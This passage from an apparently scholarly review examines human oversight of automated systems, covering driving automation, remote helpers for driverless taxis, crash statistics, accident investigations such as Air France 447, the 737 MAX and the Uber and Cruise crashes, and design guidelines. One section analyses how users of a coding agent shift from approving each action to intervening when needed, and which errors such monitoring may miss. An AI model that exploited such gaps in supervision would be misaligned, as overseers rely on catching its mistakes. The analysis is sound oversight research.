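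In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies and argued that most had given people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers described experiments with such feedback.

The average effect was +0.12 when people got feedback and −0.17 when they did not, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. The loss was clearly different from zero, but the gain came from only 24 comparisons and its likely range included zero. These opposite results may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations.

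None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the original analysis and found the same pattern. In the three studies for which they had trial-by-trial data, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI only when they had useful information to learn from.

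Berger and colleagues point out that people learn less from late or unreliable feedback. The user of a robotic arm sees within seconds whether it picked up the right cup. But a programmer who approves an agent's faulty code may not find out for months, and a group leader may never hear about a student whose meeting request the agent declined. In such jobs the designer has to supply the feedback, for example by having a colleague recheck a sample of last week's approvals and show the reviewer which ones were wrong.

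## Observations of systems in everyday use

Researchers who observe cars, taxis and software in everyday use can follow people for months or count crashes over millions of miles, which they cannot do in a laboratory session. But they can rarely choose who uses a system or when, so users and non-users may differ in other ways.

### Where drivers look

By 2023, carmakers offered partial driving automation (Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road) on more than half of new model lines in the United States. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites field studies in which drivers did other tasks more often, and looked away from the road more often and for longer, when using partial automation than when driving without it.

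In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and they did not compensate with longer looks ahead. Part of the difference may come from the road, since people often take the wheel when driving is about to get harder. A better-controlled comparison would need the same drivers on the same stretch of road with the system on and off.

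Habits also change with use. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to volunteers, ten of whom had Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, those ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction agrees with the laboratory work on complacency. Unlike participants in those experiments, who were assigned competing tasks, the drivers chose their own.

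### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

A field study cited by Cicchino gives some reason to expect a benefit. Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise than when driving by hand in similar conditions. Hard braking is only a rough guide to crashes, so Cicchino counted crashes directly, using police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022.

She compared cars of the same make that had different equipment. Some Nissan Rogues had only conventional safety systems, which brake or steer briefly when a crash is imminent, and others also had partial automation. The table gives the difference in crash rates associated with the added automation.

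| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | −26% | −43% |
| Drifting out of the lane | −25% | −31% |

Something other than the automation probably explains the better results in the first column for Rogues that had it. These cars did at least as well on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use the automation and the lane-centring function usually can't operate. The gap in lane-departure crashes was larger after dark, which suggests that better headlights helped, and people who pay for an optional system may also drive differently. In BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes.

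Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports that BMWs with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, and partial automation brought no significant further reduction. The larger reduction is hard to attribute to adaptive cruise control because, as Cicchino found, BMW also fitted those cars with a more capable emergency brake.

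Neither the police reports nor the claims show whether the automation was on at the time. This matters because many owners hardly use it. Super Cruise had never been switched on in 28% of the cars that had it, and in nearly half of the rest it was on for less than 10% of the distance driven on suitable roads. If a system prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while it was on, and an owner used it for a tenth of their motorway driving, their rate of those crashes on motorways would fall by only 2%, assuming crashes were spread evenly over the distance. A study of this size could not detect that fall, and it could equally miss a 2% rise caused by inattention.

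In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States happened on interstate highways and were of a type that partial automation might prevent. A perfect system that drivers used half the time would therefore prevent at most about 3% of crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

Tesla has published lower crash rates for driving with Autopilot than without it. The company was reporting on its own product, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Noah Goodall, which found that, after adjusting for road type, the two rates were closer than Tesla had reported.

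Cicchino concludes that partial automation should count as a convenience until there is strong evidence that it improves safety. She studied cars with early versions of these systems, so newer ones may do better. Still, like the simulator trials, her results give reason to doubt that better lane-keeping means fewer crashes.

### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but people elsewhere still help them through confusing situations. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. The answers are the companies' own descriptions of their products. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the helpers for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the replies, which describe quite different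 jobs:

| Company | What a remote helper may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a lorry information or advice when it sends a request |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes outside its usual limits |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and assess a scene or suggest a path on request |
| Waymo | Answer a car's questions and suggest a path around an obstacle |
| Tesla | Drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph |

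Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

A delay matters more when a remote helper drives than when the helper only advises. If an Aurora helper doesn't respond, the lorry is supposed to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. But a helper who steers needs a current picture of the road. The Senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose helpers may drive, gave no figure for its delays.

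Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. A car sends a question to a shared pool of helpers, and one of them answers within seconds and is then available to any other car. Unlike the supervisors of several robots in the laboratory studies, the helpers do not watch particular cars. This removes the long spells of watching that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, but each helper has to understand an unfamiliar street almost immediately.

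All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves most of them before anybody answers, but it withheld the number as a trade secret. The staffing figures are consistent with a very wide range of rates. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds of a helper's time, 70 helpers could answer up to 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. The true rate could also be a hundredth of that, with most of the helpers waiting for work.

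The companies stress that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but a case from Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this safeguard. According to School Bus Fleet, a Waymo car sent a helper the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper gave the wrong answer, and the car passed the bus while its stop sign was out. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject the answer to a question it sent because its software was unsure. The same weakness appeared in the approval experiments.

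### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, and IIHS carried out a separate one, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles | About 50 million miles |
| Main measure | Crashes with a reported injury | Crashes a person would normally report to the police |
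| Difference from human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both use crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and both rely on Waymo for the mileage. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies in the IIHS study because none of them supplied their driverless mileage.

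Comparing a taxi fleet's crashes with the public's takes judgement, because companies report even minor scrapes while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Waymo instead adjusted the human injury crash rate upward to allow for unreported crashes, to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

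The results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Another limit, raised by analysts in Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is a fair way to judge whether the taxis reduce crashes overall. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, and Waymo says no suitable public data exist for one. A designer would also want to know how much the remote helpers contribute, but the crash rates cover the cars, maps and helpers working together, and nobody has published a rate for the same cars without help.

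The evidence is consistent with the idea that removing the driver works better than asking the driver to supervise, but the studies cover mostly different roads, which makes them hard to compare. Cicchino looked for benefits mainly on freeways, while Waymo's human benchmark excludes them.

### The freeway restriction

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone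 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway trips in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department had already imposed restrictions then, and Waymo had taken corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the November halt was the company's second on California freeways in 2026.

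These events would not have changed Waymo's injury figures, because nobody was hurt. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a mistake that could kill a road worker. Regulators therefore need records of near misses as well as crashes, and the department acted on such records.

Construction closures are also the kind of unusual situation that Licklider expected people to handle. But a helper who waits for questions can step in only when a car's software detects a problem. If the software mistakes a gap between cones for an open lane, it won't request help. A company could reduce this risk by giving the cars a list of planned closures, or by having someone watch for several cars heading into the same closure. The second measure would bring back some of the monitoring that Waymo's arrangement avoids.

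### How people supervise software agents

Companies that provide software agents can see how thousands of people supervise them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

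Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The higher rate is consistent with experienced users turning off approval requests, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, while a user who has turned off the requests has to interrupt the agent to stop it. These users moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

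That could be a sensible response to approval fatigue. Experienced users may have learned which tasks the agent handles well and saved their attention for the rest. But Anthropic's figures do not include the mistakes that users missed. If the agent went wrong in 9% of turns, users might have interrupted those turns or different ones. Asking users how confident they felt would not settle this, as the laboratory study of people overseeing coding agents showed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other beginners from the start.

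Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A supervisor who waits until the end of such a turn has far more to check than one who approves a single command.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that only 0.8% of their actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce over 99% fewer requests than requiring it for every action. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, usually without information about the whole system around them. The remaining requests could also be hard to judge, like the one to send the auditor's file in the approval experiment.

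### Skill after AI becomes routine

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of Bainbridge's claim that skills fade without use. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland began using software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before and after the change.

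The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres' total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. The later patients were also different people, and fewer of them may have had adenomas. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below their earlier rate without it. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had got worse at something the software doesn't do for them, such as exposing the folds of the bowel to the camera.

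Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, an on-screen reminder that the software was not running might help them recover quickly, whereas doctors who had lost skill would need regular unaided practice.

A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then have both groups examine the same recorded colonoscopies unaided. A similar trial of the Swedish breast-screening arrangement could test Buijsman and colleagues' inference that radiologists keep their skills when they read scans separately from the AI system.

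## What accident investigations show

Crash rates show how often a system fails, but rarely how it fails. Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure from flight recorders, cameras and interviews, sometimes to within a fraction of a second. Designers can then see what the person in charge knew and could still do as the failure developed.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the captain left two copilots in charge and went out of the cockpit at about 2:02, over the Atlantic. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer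 prevented a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The captain returned a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

The ice disturbed the speed readings for only about a minute. The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never diagnosed the stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The warning later became misleading, because the computers rejected the sensor readings behind it whenever the measured speed was very low. It fell silent deep in the stall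 and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response.

Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. This is close to Bainbridge's irony, since the autopilot normally did that flying and handed it over only when something was wrong. The crew was also the last of several defences. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew of deficiencies in the probes, and that modifications had begun two days before the crash.

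The case supports designing systems that explain a handover to the pilot. A display could state what has failed, what still works and which procedure applies, and a warning should not stop while the danger is getting worse. Even with a clearer display, the pilots would have needed to know how to fly the aircraft in that state. The BEA made 41 recommendations, which covered training and simulators as well as cockpit design.

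### Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France pilots had lost their automation, while the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 were struggling against an automated function they did not know existed.

Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. A software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

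On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, read about 21 degrees too high as the plane left Jakarta. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the plane's automated MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died.

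Two switches between the seats would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Pilots learn to use them when the motor runs continuously, but MCAS paused whenever the pilot corrected it and resumed five seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a false stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. A September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct the fault, but had not included all the accompanying alerts in its simulator tests.

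Boeing had told airlines about the danger before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, Boeing's design required pilots to diagnose a fault quickly and correctly when a single sensor failed.

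Boeing later made MCAS compare two sensors, activate only once for each event, and never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. The last change resembles the laboratory finding that help should weaken when a person resists it. Designers should also tell people about any function that can move the controls, even if it is meant to act rarely.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the collision.

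| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Kept looking down |
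| 1 | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

Uber's self-driving car hit a woman at 39 mph. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

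Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over if it was real. But the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

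An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well. It would have given the operator 1.2 seconds, less than half the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds in the driving studies. She needed to be watching already, or the software needed to recognise the danger sooner.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The street was lit and nothing blocked the operator's view. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

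Uber put two employees in each car until autumn 2017, then switched to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the operator involved before the crash. The infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber had reason to know that operators were not always paying attention.

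Uber relied on the operator as a safeguard but had removed others, including the second employee in the car and Volvo's automatic emergency braking. After the crash, it restored both, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

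On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was crossing against the signal, and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with no operator on board. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to study the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study what the company told officials. It filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before it hit her, just as she landed in its lane. The firm thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. After hitting her, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and drove on.

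Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate collisions detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after this kind of side collision the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it kept moving. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, while a camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

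Exponent said an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving further. An autonomous car could follow a similar rule by staying still after hitting a person until its software can establish where the person is or someone has checked. Staying still on a fast road is also dangerous, but the Cruise car moved based on an incorrect location for the pedestrian.

Remote staff may have seen some of this. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one remote worker described seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another described seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts. The pullover lasted only about seven seconds, so a remote worker would have had to understand the scene almost at once to stop it.

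The next failure was in how Cruise reported the crash. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Its staff planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging in the first meetings with its main regulators. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior communications staff knew that it had moved.

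California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the regulators, so its finding about intent deserves some caution. Records linking a machine's behaviour to people's decisions are of little use to the public if the company does not explain what they contain.

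### A false intelligence report

The military case has much thinner evidence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

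An analyst using AI had misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) identifies the AI as a chatbot. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. Military planes were already in the air, according to sources quoted in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

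Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias, in which people trust automated information too much and overlook signs of trouble. But he acknowledges that CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how anyone found the error. That makes the diagnosis premature. The analyst may have believed a wrong answer, misread a correct one or given the chatbot bad data, and each mistake would need a different remedy.

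The reporting establishes that a person handled the AI's output before it influenced a military operation, that this did not stop the error, and that officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Attaching the original sources to each AI-assisted claim would make checking easier, but it is not known whether the officers who received this report lacked those sources.

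### What each person lacked

A person who is supposed to prevent a failure needs information, time, authority over the machine and the skill to use it. The table shows to what extent the people in each case had these.

| People | Information | Time | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France crew | Confusing speeds and warnings | About four minutes in all, less to prevent the stall | Full | No training for this failure at high altitude |
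| Lion Air crew | Did not know about MCAS | Several minutes, amid alarms | Enough, if they used the cut-out switches | No training on MCAS |
| Ethiopian crew | Knew about MCAS | A few minutes, amid alarms | Could not move the tail by hand at that speed | Disputed |
| Uber operator | Clear view, but almost no warning | More than five seconds, if watching | Full | Trained and experienced |
| Cruise remote staff | Some reportedly saw the crash | About seven seconds | Not established | Not established |
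| Military analyst | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The Uber operator came closest to having all four, but she was not paying attention. More training or a better steering wheel would not have helped her much, but a second employee or an alarm that sounded when she looked away for too long might have. More attentive pilots would not have solved Boeing's problem, because the Lion Air crew was already using everything it understood to try to control the aircraft.

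A person on board would most clearly have helped in the Cruise case. She probably could not have prevented the first impact, but she would have known not to drive on. A designer who removes the driver therefore has to replace her ordinary understanding of what has just happened, as well as her steering and braking.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator has only limited control but is the nearest and most visible person when something goes wrong. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447.

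Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes more than their share of the blame, differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Both can describe the same accident, because when control is spread across programmers, managers and suppliers, the public may blame the one person it can picture.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear and sensible rule, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But she had not designed the braking delay, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking or decided that one operator per car was enough.

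The NTSB and the BEA do not investigate accidents to assign blame, but a statement of "probable cause" that begins with the operator's failure makes it easy for others to look no further than the operator.

Blaming the right person can also distract from a machine's part in an accident. In the San Francisco accident, police found the Nissan driver most at fault, but early news reports had left that driver out. Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting those reports and said too little about what their own car did next.

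Designers can look for moral crumple zones before an accident. For each foreseeable failure, they can ask who would get the blame and whether that person would have the information, time, authority and skill to prevent it. If not, the company should change the job or accept the responsibility itself. This applies the rule from work on meaningful human control that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability.

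### Rescues that nobody investigates

Accident reports cannot show how often people fail as supervisors. Investigators who examine only crashes will see only the safety drivers who failed, even if drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous software errors.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, the crew used the cut-out switches, and the flight landed safely. Their recovery became widely known only because the next flight crashed. The crew did not mention the switches or the continuous stall warning in the maintenance log, so neither the engineers nor the next crew learned how serious the fault had been.

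The NTSB report contains smaller examples of operators intervening. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In an earlier incident, another Uber operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane and hit a parked car instead. This incident is on the list of 37 crashes and incidents because it ended in a collision, and it would not have been counted if the operator had avoided both vehicles.

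Some rescues do become famous. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm. But people remember Petrov because the stakes were so high, and his story is no more useful than a crash for estimating the usual success rate.

The BEA partly corrected this bias by studying other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Such comparisons help investigators see what the crews who coped did differently, but they depend on somebody having reported the event or kept the data.

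Companies could collect more of this evidence themselves. In Uber's test cars, an operator who took over could press one of two icons on a tablet to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. An engineer could then simulate what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. To calculate a success rate, the company would also have to search its recordings for hazards the operator missed that happened to end harmlessly.

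## Design guidelines, standards and law

Few designers can run an experiment or study accident reports for every feature they build. Instead, they can use guidelines, technical standards and laws, which list what experts or legislators think a good system should do. Designers need to know whether following these lists helps, but researchers have mostly checked whether people understand the advice and like the results, which is easier to test.

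### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 20 years of advice into 18 short rules for products that use AI. The team, most of them at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from companies, press articles and research papers, and sorted them into 35 concepts. They dropped concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples in existing products, and the team merged, split or dropped rules until it had 18.

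The final list includes "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" and "Support efficient correction". Eight of the 18 guidelines match principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. But the team left out that paper's rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing, because a designer cannot check it by looking at a screen.

The process also removed advice that matters for autonomous systems. An early version included guidelines to inform the user when to take control and to fall back on a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either in products such as email and photo software, so it merged both into "Scope services when in doubt", under which a product should ask or do less when the user's goal is uncertain. In a partly automated car, telling the driver when to take over is one of the main design problems. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that such cars and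 surgical robots may need separate guidelines.

To test the list, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design each examined one of 20 popular products, such as a route planner, a step counter or a voice assistant. They reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it violated one, 89 in between and 106 where the guideline did not apply. Products often failed to explain their behaviour. One route planner, for example, labelled a route "best" without giving its criteria.

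The trial shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products, but not that following them helps, because nobody measured whether people made fewer mistakes with the products that complied. Amershi and colleagues also counted both violations and applications as evidence that a guideline was relevant, so a guideline that most products ignored could score as highly as one that most followed.

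The practitioners sometimes disagreed about what they saw. One thought a route planner could hardly be biased, while another noticed that a planner used a healthy person's walking speed for everybody. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a varied group of evaluators would find more of these problems.

### What people prefer and what helps them

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) surveyed ordinary users instead. Each respondent read about two fictional office programs that were identical except that one followed a guideline and the other violated it. Of 1,043 respondents, 904 (87%) preferred the program that followed the guideline.

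Support varied between guidelines. Only 40 of 66 people wanted a text editor to define acronyms according to their workplace; others feared this would limit their choices or invade their privacy. By contrast, 64 of 65 preferred a program that explained its behaviour.

Two of the 18 surveys failed because respondents did not notice the intended difference. One compared a program that offered slide designs "you might like" with a version, meant to sound overconfident, that offered designs "you will like". Of 60 people, 22 could not tell the versions apart, and another 20 noticed the change in wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the program worked. If a designer relies on a hedging word to warn users about errors, many users will probably miss the warning.

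The near-unanimous vote for explanations illustrates how preference and performance can differ. Explanations made no significant overall difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, and the designs that best protected people from bad advice about meals were the ones they liked least. Li and colleagues' respondents were also imagining a product rather than using one. The survey therefore helps predict whether people will accept a feature, but an engineer would still have to test whether it improves their decisions.

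### Principles for symbiotic AI

Another way to make a list is to extract it from published research. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, define symbiotic AI as a deep, continuing collaboration in which people and AI strengthen each other. Their searches returned 762 results, which they narrowed to 58 papers from 2022 to 2024. From these they drew four principles:

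- **Transparency:** people can get an explanation of an output and understand what it means.
- **Fairness:** the system gives accurate information and does not discriminate.
- **Automation level:** the designer balances automation against human control.
- **Protection:** the system safeguards privacy, safety and security.

They added three broader properties: trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability.

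This list has little to do with symbiosis. All five searches were for papers about the EU's AI Act. Only one also required the phrase "symbiotic AI" (or its longer form), and it found a single paper. The principles therefore summarise what scholars, mostly writing about law, discuss in connection with the Act. A bank's fraud filter could satisfy all four principles even if nobody worked closely with it. Calvano and colleagues accept that the three properties are not enough to make a system symbiotic.

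The principles also don't specify features. For example, they list "automation level" as a choice to make but give no recommended answer. Calvano and colleagues found that most of the papers proposed no technical solutions, that the field had no standard way to evaluate a system, and that researchers had paid little attention to psychology. A design team could use the four headings as a checklist of topics, but it would need a further method, such as value-sensitive design, to turn "fairness" into something an engineer can build.

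### Layers and grades of oversight

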